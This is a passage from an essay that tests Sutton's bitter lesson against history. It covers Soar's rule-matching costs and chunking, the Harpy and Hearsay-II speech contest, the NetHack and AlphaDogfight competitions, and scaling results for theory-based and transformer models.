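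Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988), in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, then tested parallel matching on a real machine with 16 processors. OPS5 is a rule language that also uses Rete. With 13 processes, matching in one program ran 12.4 times faster, close to the ideal of 13. In a tournament-scheduling program, it ran at most 2.7 times faster. The conditions in two of that program's 17 rules had no variables in common, so every fact that fitted one condition could combine with every fact that fitted another. The researchers used their knowledge of the task to rewrite those two rules, which raised the speed-up to 5.1 times.

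A comparison in the same article favours the resource explanation. Before using any parallel hardware, the researchers replaced the standard Lisp version of OPS5 with an optimised one written in C, and programs ran 12 to 25 times faster on a single processor. This speedup from ordinary software engineering was as large as the one from the parallel machine, and it suggests how much speed rule-based programs were losing because nobody had done this work.

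Gupta and colleagues expected Soar to benefit more than OPS5 from parallel hardware. Doorenbos later found that with larger collections of learned rules, a single fact could affect tens of thousands of rules, not just a few. But most of the resulting work was the empty activations that Rete/UL eliminates, which left between 7 and 23 useful activations for each change to working memory, depending on the program. One program, Dispatcher, fired about 20 rules per step. If each rule made one change, a step would provide roughly 400 small tasks, some of which would have to wait for others. That would leave most of a graphics processor idle. It is hard to argue that Soar merely lost the hardware lottery, because it is not clear what chip would have suited it much better.

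Another way to use many processors is to run many copies of Soar on different problems and pool their chunks. This avoids the difficulty of splitting up a single match, and it would give Soar far more practice in the same time. But Dispatcher's results suggest that it did not lack practice, because 33 times as much brought no visible reduction in steps.

### A new matcher in 2025

Rules that are slow to match remain a problem in current Soar. Weitekamp, who builds programs that people can teach by example, found that his programs very regularly learned rules that would overwhelm Rete. He compared matchers on a made-up office task in which a rule has to choose an employee and one or more colleagues to send valentines to, with 50 objects in working memory. Soar took 3 milliseconds to match the rule for one colleague, 800 milliseconds for two and 665 seconds for three. With four, Weitekamp stopped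 it after ten hours.

More computing power helps little when matching time grows this fast. Adding a third colleague to the rule made matching about 830 times slower, so a computer a thousand times faster would have allowed roughly one more colleague in the rule.

Weitekamp's own matcher, CORGI, took 2 milliseconds or less in every case, with up to five colleagues. For each condition that relates two variables, such as "these two people live in different cities", it keeps a table of which pairs of objects are compatible, instead of storing combinations. With *N* objects, a table has at most *N*² entries, however many variables the rule has. CORGI then works backwards through the tables and produces complete matches one at a time, on demand. This is enough for a program that needs only one match. Soar normally fires a rule for every match it finds, so it would have to become more selective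 to get the full benefit.

Weitekamp states that the time to find one match grows only with the square of the number of objects. That can't hold for every possible rule unless P = NP, which would mean that a vast class of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions. Doorenbos pointed out that matching a single rule is NP-hard, because a rule can encode a hard puzzle, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries look the same. A table can show which colours are allowed for each pair of neighbours, but a program may still colour most of the map before discovering that no colour is left for the last country, and then have to go back. So CORGI probably makes many troublesome rules fast to match, but not all of them. The valentine task was also designed to show Rete at its worst, and it tested only a single round of matching.

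Still, a single researcher found a large improvement to a basic part of Soar more than 35 years after Tambe and Newell had described expensive chunks. Either few people were working on the problem, which supports the resource explanation, or the people who were didn't think it was the main thing holding Soar back. The second possibility would be a reason to look at what Soar was learning rather than how quickly it could match what it had learned.

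### Getting faster and learning something new

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich distinguished two kinds of learning. Knowledge-level learning gives a program knowledge it did not have before, even implicitly. Symbol-level learning only lets it use its existing knowledge more efficiently. He classified chunking as symbol-level learning. In the jug puzzle, Soar could already work out that pouring was the best move, and the chunk saved it from working this out again.

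*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, a 1990 analysis of the similar learning method in Prodigy, supports this view. It describes a program called Static that derived useful rules from the hand-written description of a task without solving any practice problems. In some cases these rules were as good as the ones Prodigy had learned from practice, so the knowledge in Prodigy's rules must already have been in the description.

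Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell replied in the late 1980s that Soar could also use chunking to learn new facts. Suppose Soar reads in a database that Fred works in marketing. The obvious chunk would be "if the database lists Fred in marketing, then Fred works in marketing", which is useless once the database is closed. They instead had Soar construct the fact from parts it already knew, by trying different people and departments, and use the database only as advice about which combination to keep. Chunking leaves such advice out of a rule's conditions, so the new rule can supply the fact from memory, though the same omission makes some chunks slow to match.

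Dispatcher used a version of this technique. In the 1992 experiment, about 38% of its chunks stored facts from the database, and it solved 42 of the 200 problems without consulting the database. Radar and SCA went further and learned to classify examples they hadn't seen. So chunking did more than make Soar faster.

But in these programs, most of the method for learning came from the programmer. SCA's 48 hand-written rules determined how to generalise from an example, by ignoring most of its features at first and using more of them later. Chunking just stored the result, usually as one new rule per example (SCA-Random learned 119,902 rules from 120,000 examples). Someone who wanted Soar to learn from text or photographs would have had to invent a suitable way of generalising for each and write it as production rules. Each new ability would have taken a good deal of human effort, so Sutton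 would see this as a method that scales with human effort.

Dietterich's distinction does not settle the matter by itself, however. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, and every good move follows from those rules. By his standard it learned nothing new about the game either, but it turned computation into superhuman play. Symbol-level learning alone can therefore greatly improve a program that already has a complete description of its task.

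AlphaZero could do this because its neural network gives a useful estimate for positions it has never seen. A chunk applies only if all its conditions hold. The conditions can contain variables, so a chunk may cover many situations, but Soar cannot use a chunk that nearly fits. This would help explain why about 90% of Dispatcher's chunks were never reused, and why another 6,350 problems seem to have added so little. The problem with Soar's learning curve was that it measured how quickly Soar could solve a type of problem it could already solve, and that the improvement apparently stopped. The curve's early shape was not a problem, since neural networks also improve along power-law curves with diminishing returns.

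### Is this a fault of Soar or of hand-built structure?

Rosenbloom thinks only tractability might in principle stop cognitive architectures from matching the breadth of language models. He means both how the computation grows as a system acquires more knowledge and whether it finishes in time to be useful. Language models have trouble only with finishing in time, because they need enormous amounts of computation, but the amount doesn't explode when they process an awkward combination of facts. In cognitive architectures it can explode, either in matching a single rule or in deliberate search. On the other hand, architectures learn from one experience at a time with little computation. Rosenbloom suggests that language models may need so much data partly because they can't work through combinations internally and have to be trained on more of them.

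He calls the overall comparison messy, and the experiments support that view, since they don't fit an explanation based on resources alone. A thousand times more computing power would have let a badly behaved rule refer to only one more object, early parallel machines gave speed-ups of about tenfold, and Dispatcher's extra practice produced no measurable gain in steps. These results suggest that the Soar group of 1992, given a modern data centre and nothing else, would have wasted most of it.

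Extra engineering might have helped Soar more than extra hardware. Rewriting a Lisp program in C, unlinking empty joins and storing pairs instead of combinations each made matching at least ten times faster on some tasks, and each took a few people at most. A larger project could have found such improvements sooner. It might also have replaced chunking with a method that generalises better, which is what Soar needed most. But that would have changed the design, and the resource explanation is that the original design would have been good enough with more resources.

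Soar's particular design best explains its difficulties. Its rules must match completely, its matcher stores every combination, and its learning method adds a separate rule for nearly every result. Other hand-built structures need not share these difficulties. Convolution, for example, takes a fixed amount of computation for an image of a given size, no matter what is in the image.

A supporter of the bitter lesson can fairly reply that Sutton warns about these faults. Chunking did not keep turning computation into ability, so by his standard it was the wrong kind of learning method to build in, although its designers had intended it to be general. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about the rest of Soar. None of them kept the impasses, subgoals and separate memories and gave Soar a better way to learn, so they can't show whether that structure would have helped a stronger learner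 or held it back.

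## What happened when hand-built and learned systems competed on the same task?

Soar never had a fair match against a neural network, but other hand-built systems have competed with learned ones in public contests. Hand-built systems won at speech recognition in 1976 and at the computer game NetHack in 2021, while a learned system won a series of simulated dogfights in 2020. However, the contestants had very different budgets, and some combined learning with hand-coding.

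### Hearsay-II against Harpy

In 1971 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a five-year project on speech understanding. Its goals came from a study group led by Allen Newell, who later helped design Soar. The goal was a system that, by 1976, could understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A misheard word did not count as a misunderstanding if the system still got the meaning of the sentence right.

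Carnegie Mellon University built two of the systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Both answered spoken questions about a collection of documents, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" They used the same 1,011-word vocabulary, the same grammar and the same first stage of sound processing. They differed mainly in how they organised and searched their knowledge.

Hearsay-II divided the work among separate programs called knowledge sources, each handling one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated only through a shared memory called the blackboard. One knowledge source might post a guess that part of the recording was "Feigenbaum". Another would then predict which words could come next, and a third would check those predictions against the sound. A scheduler gave priority to the most promising guesses. Since no knowledge source called another directly, researchers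 could add or replace one without rewriting the rest. Soar's rules are similarly independent, since they also react to whatever appears in a shared working memory.

In one experiment, Hearsay-II got 29% of sentences wrong with its scheduler and 48% without it. The scheduler also cut processing time by more than half.

Harpy did most of its work before recognizing any speech. A compiler turned the grammar into a network in which every path was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

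To recognise a sentence, Harpy went through the recording one short segment at a time and scored how well each path matched the sound so far. It dropped any path whose score fell too far behind the best one, a method called beam search. When many paths had similar scores, Harpy kept them all and slowed down, but it kept only a few when one was clearly ahead. It typically had to match only about 3% of the network's nodes.

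The table gives the official results from September 1976. It includes two systems from other organisations: HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and one from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 9% (26% with a harder grammar) | 85 |
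| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and SDC's system worked on different tasks with much looser grammars, so their error rates are not comparable with those of Carnegie Mellon's systems. Even the comparison between Harpy and Hearsay-II is uncertain, because with 22 test sentences, an error rate of 9% means two mistakes, and one more would have made it 14%. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, gives Hearsay-II an error rate of 16% on about 100 sentences, although these came from the system's training data and should have been easier. He led the Carnegie Mellon group and contributed to both systems, so he had no obvious reason to favour one. Harpy was probably more accurate, though it is hard to know by how much, and it certainly needed less computation.

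Hearsay-II's developers offered three reasons for Harpy's win. Harpy was efficient enough to keep doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the sounds between words, which Hearsay-II could have used too. And Harpy's developers had tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test used fewer resources and partly because they had settled its design earlier. Hearsay-II's developers did a major reorganisation of its knowledge sources in August 1976, a month before the official results.

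Engineering effort explains some of the result, which fits the resource explanation. But the amount of tuning also depended on the design, because a simple mechanism that runs quickly is easier to test, and each test makes the next improvement easier to find.

People wrote the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for word boundaries in both systems. Harpy learned little more than how each speaker's sounds matched its labels, from about 20 sentences per speaker. The contest is therefore almost no evidence about whether learned knowledge beats hand-written knowledge. But a simple mechanism that searched more did beat an elaborate one, which gives some support to the middle version of the bitter lesson, that researchers should not hand-design the mechanisms of thought. Newell took the result seriously enough to work out how Harpy, expressed in production rules, might serve as a model of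 human speech understanding.

### Does Sutton describe this contest correctly?

Sutton cites the same contest in his essay as a win for statistical methods. He writes that these methods used hidden Markov models and "did much more computation" than their rivals. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the product of a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly. It includes the probability of moving from each state to the next and of each state producing particular sounds. A recogniser uses these probabilities to find the most likely sequence of words.

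Harpy does not fit this description. Carnegie Mellon did have a system based on a hidden Markov model, James Baker's Dragon, which it first demonstrated in 1974. According to Reddy, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, but ran 5 to 10 times slower. Bruce Lowerre then studied which design choices had mattered in the two systems. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the resulting system, which kept Dragon's single network but removed the probabilities of moving between states. Harpy also used the least computation of the four systems in the 1976 results.

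Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group, remembered the project differently. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), he calls Dragon clearly the best of the project's recognisers and Harpy the best of those that relied on templates and hand-written rules. If he is right, Sutton's account is close to the truth. But Jelinek gives no figures, and he was a leading champion of hidden Markov models. His memory also seems unreliable, since he illustrates the project's task with questions about ships and submarines, while Carnegie Mellon's final systems answered questions about documents. He confirms that IBM, which had the largest statistical effort, attended the project's meetings but did not compete.

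*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups Harpy with Dragon and later statistical systems because they all looked for the best overall fit across every level of speech at once, whereas Hearsay used semi-independent modules. One could defend Sutton by counting Harpy as a statistical system in spirit on this basis. The grouping fairly describes what Harpy and Dragon had in common, but it doesn't consider whether a system learned its knowledge from data, which matters most for Sutton's argument.

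Sutton's description fits the comparison between Dragon and Hearsay-I better than it fits the final contest. It also fits what happened over the next decade. IBM had started its speech group partly because it worried that customers might stop needing faster computers, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of computation. The group chose the word sequence *W* that was most probable given the recorded sound *A*:

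best *W* = the *W* that maximises P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

P(*A* | *W*) is the probability of the sound *A* if someone said the words *W*, and P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound alike, so P(*A* | *W*) is similar for both, but P(*W*) is higher for the first in most conversations. One of IBM's linguists promised to "just make a little grammar" to supply P(*W*), but never did. The group instead estimated P(*W*) by counting how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text.

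KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, reports a comparison that Jelinek later showed on a slide. The recogniser was 35% accurate when experts estimated the statistics for a set of pronunciations, and 75% accurate when a program estimated them from data. The slide evidently didn't explain the test conditions, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the comparison tests Sutton's claim much more directly than the 1976 contest did, because people supplied the same pronunciations both times and only the source of the statistics changed.

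In 1987 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx combined hidden Markov models with Harpy's search method, and it could recognise speech from people it had not been trained on. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that word recognition errors fell more than fivefold in a decade, and credits better models and search along with faster computers. From about 2010, neural networks handled more of the recognition process. Huang and colleagues explain that researchers had spent years designing ways to summarise sound for a recogniser, partly by imitating human hearing. With neural networks, they went back to rawer data and let the network learn its own summaries.

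Hearsay-II's developers had predicted that Harpy's approach would work poorly on more complicated tasks, since all its knowledge had to fit into one network that grew with the task. Yet by the late 1990s, systems descended from Dragon and Harpy could take dictation with a practically unlimited vocabulary. Beam search, Harpy's general mechanism, remained the most widely used search technique for decades, much longer than Harpy's hand-written knowledge stayed in use.

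### NetHack

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. The player has to descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out, which can take hundreds of thousands of moves. The dungeon is different every time, and a player whose character dies has to start over.

In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS held a competition to find the best NetHack-playing program. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that 483 entrants made 631 submissions. The organisers set up separate prizes for programs with and without neural networks, to encourage a direct contest between them. Each finalist could submit three versions, and the organisers tested each version on 4,096 games. They ranked programs first by games won and then by median score. No program won a game, so the median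 score decided the result.

Programs without neural networks took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, from a team called RAPH. RAPH's entry was itself a hybrid that used a neural network to fight monsters and hand-written routines to explore, eat and manage its equipment. Hand-written rules decided when each took over. Its developers compared this design to Sutton's options, although most of its routines were hand-written.

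### How AutoAscend played

AutoAscend is a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of routines with conditions that determine which one runs. For example, if it detects a monster while exploring a level, it can switch to fighting. If its health then falls too low, it breaks off to heal. Its developers wrote a routine for each of these activities, and for others such as solving the box-pushing puzzles on some levels.

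AutoAscend first turned the text on the screen into an organised record of the game. It kept track of levels it had left, which monsters were peaceful and what was in its bags. It also identified unknown objects, for instance from their prices in shops. For each move in a fight, it considered 34 actions. It could move, strike, shoot or use a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write a word on the floor to frighten weaker monsters. A hand-written formula scored each action, and the program took the one with the highest score. Its damage calculations came from NetHack's source code and a players' wiki.

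Simple rules were enough to keep many characters fed. AutoAscend ate fresh corpses that were safe to eat, and ate its stored rations when it got hungry. If it began to faint from hunger, it prayed for help, but not within 500 turns of its last prayer. The developers remark in Hambro and colleagues' paper that managing food improved results significantly, especially for characters who were poor fighters.

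AutoAscend could play only one game and did not learn, so it is not a cognitive architecture. It is more like TacAir-Soar, which has thousands of hand-written rules, than like Soar itself. Its victory is therefore evidence, at least over the length of one competition, against the weak version of the bitter lesson, which is that researchers should not hand-code domain knowledge.

### Why the learners struggled

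In NetHack, picking up food may keep a character alive thousands of moves later, but a program that learns from its score has no easy way to connect the two. Useful plans, such as finding a particular town, take many steps, so the program is unlikely to complete one by chance and find out that it helps. The program also has 113 keys to choose from, some of which open menus. One popular starting program often got stuck exploring these menus instead of the dungeon.

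Human players get around such problems by reading guides. AutoAscend's developers could write the advice into their program, but nobody knew a good way to give it to a reinforcement learner. The learners had to rediscover what was already on the wiki, so AutoAscend started with more knowledge.

All contestants used the same type of computer and played the same number of games in the final tests, but their preparation was unequal. The organisers gave teams building learned systems working example programs, while teams coding by hand had to start from scratch, often writing many thousands of lines. Teams also trained their networks on whatever hardware they had. One team released an example program that reached an average score of about 700 after less than a day of training on a single graphics card.

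Kakao Brain, a South Korean company, trained on a larger scale than that. It used 16 graphics processors to train several networks, including separate ones for five of the game's harder characters. Each network practised for 10 billion steps, which would take about 28 hours at the speed the team reported, so six would take about a week. Even if the processors had run at maximum speed all week, they would have performed only about 10²¹ operations, a few hundred thousand times fewer than it took to train Grok 4. The competition therefore showed that hand-coding could beat reinforcement learning trained with little computation, but it did not test what reinforcement learning could do with far more.

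The winner was also far from mastering the game. Its score of 5,300 was barely better than a beginner's, while winning human games average about 7 million. Some teams, including the makers of leading neural entries, kept their characters on the safer first level or ended games early to raise their median scores, so a higher score did not necessarily mean that a system was closer to winning. Learned systems were also improving quickly. The best neural entry scored nearly five times as much as the reinforcement-learning program that researchers had published with the NetHack software a year earlier.

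### Did more data and bigger networks close the gap?

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried to find out by training networks to imitate AutoAscend, so that the networks did not have to discover good play by chance. They recorded about 110,000 of AutoAscend's games, with more than 3 billion moves, and noted which of its routines had produced each move. They then trained several kinds of network on these recordings, some of which also practised by playing. The table gives average scores.

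| Player | Imitation only | Imitation and practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic network | 658 | 1,204 |
| Basic network with AutoAscend's routines labelled | 931 | 1,551 |
| Network with a transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| Network with a transformer and labelled routines | 1,151 | 1,346 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | |

AutoAscend still scored more than five times as much as the best network. The networks' scores levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of recorded games approached 100,000, so more recordings seemed unlikely to close the gap. A network with twice as many adjustable weights did worse than the smaller one. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not be enough.

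That conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. They varied the size of the network and the amount of data, but they trained every network for only 48 hours on one graphics processor. They report that performance had levelled off by then, which is a reason to doubt that a few more days would have helped, but it is little evidence about what a thousand times more computation would do. The experiment also tested imitation more than learning in general. The networks were trained to copy AutoAscend's moves from the screen, without the detailed records that AutoAscend kept and used to choose those moves.

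The networks trained with the labels had a built-in structure. One part predicted which of AutoAscend's routines should be active, and a separate part for that routine then chose the move. This structure raised the basic network's score by about 40%. It lowered the score of the transformer, which was better at fitting the recordings, when the transformer learned only by imitation. That difference disappeared when the transformer also learned by practice. One experiment on a small budget can't establish a general rule, but the results are what one would expect if structure helps a weak learner more than a strong one.

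Later systems used language models to play the game. These models are trained on text that includes NetHack guides, so they can use written advice that the learners of 2021 could not. By early 2026, the best language-model runs had reached about 12.6% on a scale that measures how far a player gets through the game. This figure is not comparable with AutoAscend's score, because a player can earn points without getting closer to winning. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the figure does not show the limit of what language models can do.

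If a language model does learn to win at NetHack, it will have relied on players' written advice, as AutoAscend did. But AutoAscend's developers had to turn each piece of advice into code, which took them months for a single game.

### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters against one another. Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program it had trained by deep reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

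One of the losing teams was SoarTech, a company that John Laird co-founded and that has built many systems on Soar. SoarTech uses other methods too, including machine learning, so its loss can't count against Soar without evidence that its program ran on Soar. The trials were not a clear contest between learning and hand-coding, since the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, also used deep reinforcement learning.

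All the programs flew the same simulated aircraft with only guns, and they knew exactly where the opponent was, which a real pilot has to work out. The human pilot was also used to training rules that forbid the dangerous head-on attacks that Heron's program used to great effect. These conditions suited a learner, as did the dogfight itself, which lasts only minutes, has a clear winner, and can be simulated an enormous number of times. In NetHack, a player may not find out for thousands of moves whether a decision was good. Winning dogfights also shows little about the broader job that TacAir-Soar did.

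Learned systems have since moved from simulators to real aircraft. DARPA and the US Air Force began flying AI programs on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A practised dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A in case they had to take over.

### How long does a hand-built lead last?

Harpy and AutoAscend led for similar reasons. Their developers understood the task well enough to write down what mattered, while learning systems lacked the data or computation to learn it. In speech recognition, the lead lasted about a decade, until researchers had enough recordings and fast enough computers to estimate probabilities instead of writing rules. In NetHack, AutoAscend was still well ahead of networks trained on its games two years after the competition. In dogfighting, where practice was easy and the result of each fight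 was clear, a learning system already led at the first large public trial.

The bitter lesson and the resource explanation both predict an early lead for hand-built systems. Telling them apart would require giving both hand-built and learned systems more resources and seeing which improved faster. AutoAscend could not have used a thousand times more computation without a redesign, because it neither learned nor searched far ahead. More programmers could have added more routines, but its developers thought the most promising next step was to replace their formula for scoring actions in a fight with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

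## Does built-in structure stop helping as data and compute grow?

The contests in speech, NetHack and dogfighting each compared systems at one level of resources, but the bitter lesson is about what happens as resources grow. Testing it requires scaling curves, which plot each approach's performance against compute, data or experience. Researchers have drawn such curves for psychological theories, network designs and physical symmetries, and the results vary widely with the kind of structure.

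### Head starts and slopes

In many learning systems, error falls along a power law:

error = *a* × *C*^-*b*

Here *C* is compute as a multiple of some starting amount, *a* is the error at that amount, and *b* is the slope, or how quickly error falls as compute grows. Structure that lowers *a* cuts error by the same proportion at every level of compute. Changing *b* matters more in the long run, because even a slightly steeper slope eventually outweighs any reduction in *a*.

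Suppose a system with built-in structure has an error of 0.5 × *C*^-0.05, and a system without it has an error of 1.0 × *C*^-0.10, where *C* is compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The structure halves the error at the start, but it also halves the exponent, so the error falls more slowly as compute grows. The two errors are equal when *C*^0.05 = 2, which means *C* = 2^20, or about a million times the starting compute.

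| Compute (multiple of the start) | Error with structure | Error without structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| About 1 million (2^20) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Someone who compared the systems at a thousand times the starting compute would find about 30% less error with built-in structure, and would wrongly conclude that structure wins in the long run. They might never discover the mistake, because twenty doublings of training compute would have taken 33 years at the pre-2010 growth rate and would take ten years at the later rate.

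Small errors in measuring a slope can move the predicted crossing by decades. For example, if the slope without structure were 0.08 instead of 0.10, the curves would cross at about ten billion times the starting compute.

The bitter lesson predicts that such curves will cross and that the system with less structure will then perform better. But if the slopes are equal, the more structured system keeps the same proportional lead at every scale, and if structure makes the slope steeper, the lead grows. If structure rules out the right answer, error eventually stops falling, however much data or compute the system gets.

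### Theories of human choice

Psychologists have long studied how people choose between gambles, such as $0 for certain or an even chance of winning or losing $100. Most people take the $0. One of the most successful theories, BEAST, combines each gamble's average payoff with several human tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding regret. Like much of Soar's design, it consists of researchers' ideas about how minds work.

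Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used BEAST as the starting point for a neural network. They first trained the network to reproduce the theory's predictions of people's choices in about 100,000 invented problems. They then trained it on real choices, which could correct BEAST's errors. For comparison, they also trained a network that started from random weights.

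When data was scarce, starting from the theory, BEAST, made a network's predictions much more accurate. On a set of problems from a 2015 prediction contest, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.0739, BEAST alone had 0.0099, and the network that started from BEAST had 0.0053.

To test the effect of more data, Bourgin and colleagues collected over 240,000 choices on 13,006 problems. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained both kinds of network on growing shares of the rest. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the mean squared error was 0.039 for networks that started at random and 0.016 for those that started from BEAST. The networks therefore typically misjudged the share of people who would choose a gamble by about 20 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

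The theory's accuracy advantage shrank to 0.0009 with a quarter of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all of it, about 10,400 problems, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.00947 and 0.00945, so both networks were typically off by just under 10 percentage points. BEAST still made training faster.

Some of this convergence was probably unavoidable. Only about 16 people answered each problem, so part of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict. Two networks that approach this limit will have similar total errors even if one is still better at predicting the rest.

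In this experiment, further training could overwrite the theory. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues instead built theories into networks as constraints that training could not remove. They used almost 10,000 choice problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier collection.

The most constrained network could learn only how much people value each amount of money. In 81.4% of problems, it identified the gamble that most people preferred. Another network could also learn how people distort probabilities, which is part of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice. It reached 82.3%. An unconstrained network, which could learn any relationship between the two gambles and people's choices, reached 84.8%.

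Theories written by people usually predicted better than the networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had supplied, but the networks did better with more. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories too simple, since a researcher can't justify a complicated theory with a few dozen problems.

Peterson and colleagues then designed a new structured model, which blends two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities, depending on the gambles. Its components look much like classic theories. It predicted new problems as well as the unconstrained network did and needed less data to do so. So structure was useful even with the full dataset, but the researchers had worked out which structure to build in by studying where the unconstrained network predicted better than older theories.

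The pattern has since recurred in research on games. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports that a deep network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network to produce an interpretable model.

Other results are more favourable to theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which 20 entries had 210 problems to learn from and 60 new ones to predict. Bourgin and colleagues won by giving a learning algorithm both BEAST's predictions and features based on its ideas. A theory with no machine learning came second, with no statistically significant difference from the winner. The only entry that used no theory came 16th.

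One would expect theory to help with so few problems, but Plonsky and colleagues also found that this kind of hybrid outperforms deep learning on large datasets. The later version of the work, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly by itself. In the earlier contest data, for example, a simple version of prospect theory had an error of 0.1406 alone, but only 0.0232 when a learning algorithm used its predictions as one input among others.

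The advantage of built-in theory therefore does not always shrink with more data, although it did in Bourgin and colleagues' experiment. Theory seems to stay useful longer as guidance that a learner can correct than as a complete account of behaviour.

Many studies of theory-based networks use only one scale, so they can't measure how the benefit of built-in structure changes with data or compute. For example, Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a small network with separate "intuition" and "deliberation" pathways to predict how people answer 64 logic problems. The deliberation pathway's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary network with about four times as many weights. This difference was not statistically reliable, and nobody knows whether more data would widen or remove it.

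### Centaur

Predicting behaviour in psychology experiments is a core use of cognitive architectures, especially ACT-R. Centaur is a language model that does this for any experiment that people can describe in words. Its developers further trained an existing language model on data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025).

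Centaur predicts the choices of participants it wasn't trained on better than existing cognitive models do. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, it also generalises to experiments with new cover stories, changed task structures, and entirely new domains. The further training also made its internal activity correspond more closely to human brain activity.

Centaur's success is a serious defeat for hand-built models, which were supposed to be good at exactly this task. But it doesn't show whether built-in structure helps less as data and compute grow. Centaur also had a different design from its rivals and a language model's knowledge of human writing, which probably includes a good deal of psychology, so we can't tell how much of its success came from having far more data. It would be hard to give an ACT-R model the same advantages, since a model of one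 experiment has no obvious way to use millions of choices from 159 others.

Critics have argued that Centaur may rely on shortcuts. In many experiments, a participant's next choice resembles earlier ones, so a model could predict it fairly well from those alone. One way to check is to change the instructions so that people would answer differently, and see whether the predictions change too. Centaur's success with altered tasks suggests that it doesn't rely on the crudest shortcuts, but it could still rely on subtler ones.

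Another criticism is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Rosenbloom says it lacks "lawfulness", meaning coherent, general principles. A symbolic model's rules may express such principles, but don't always, while Centaur's knowledge is spread over many numerical weights. He adds that an explanation of such a system would be, at best, a cognitive theory of that system.

Centaur's developers see it as a tool for finding theories. In a case study, they asked a language model to explain in words how people had behaved in a decision-making experiment, as a first step towards an understandable model. Peterson and colleagues did something similar with gambles. Using Centaur this way answers the complaint that a predictive model is useless for explanation, but it also means accepting that Centaur is not itself the explanation.

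Sutton's bitter lesson is a claim about performance, so by its standard prediction matters more than explanation. But many of ACT-R's users would consider a model a failure if it predicted perfectly and explained nothing.

### Designs for language models

In language modelling, nearly all the knowledge is learned, and designers mostly decide how information moves through the network. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022) trained over 100 models of about ten designs, each with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. They trained every model on the same text for the same number of steps, then tested the models on language tasks.

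The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The Evolved Transformer adds convolution to the ordinary transformer's attention mechanism. The third design uses convolution alone, so each of its layers combines only nearby words.

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer | Convolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny (about 20 million weights) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 51.3 |
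| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 59.9 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 65.6 |
| Extra large (2 to 3 billion weights) | 81.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three. As in the example with the crossing curves, someone who tested only small models would have picked the wrong design for larger ones. But automated search had found this design, so the failure can't be blamed on human intuition. The design that a person or program selects at one scale may not be the best at another.

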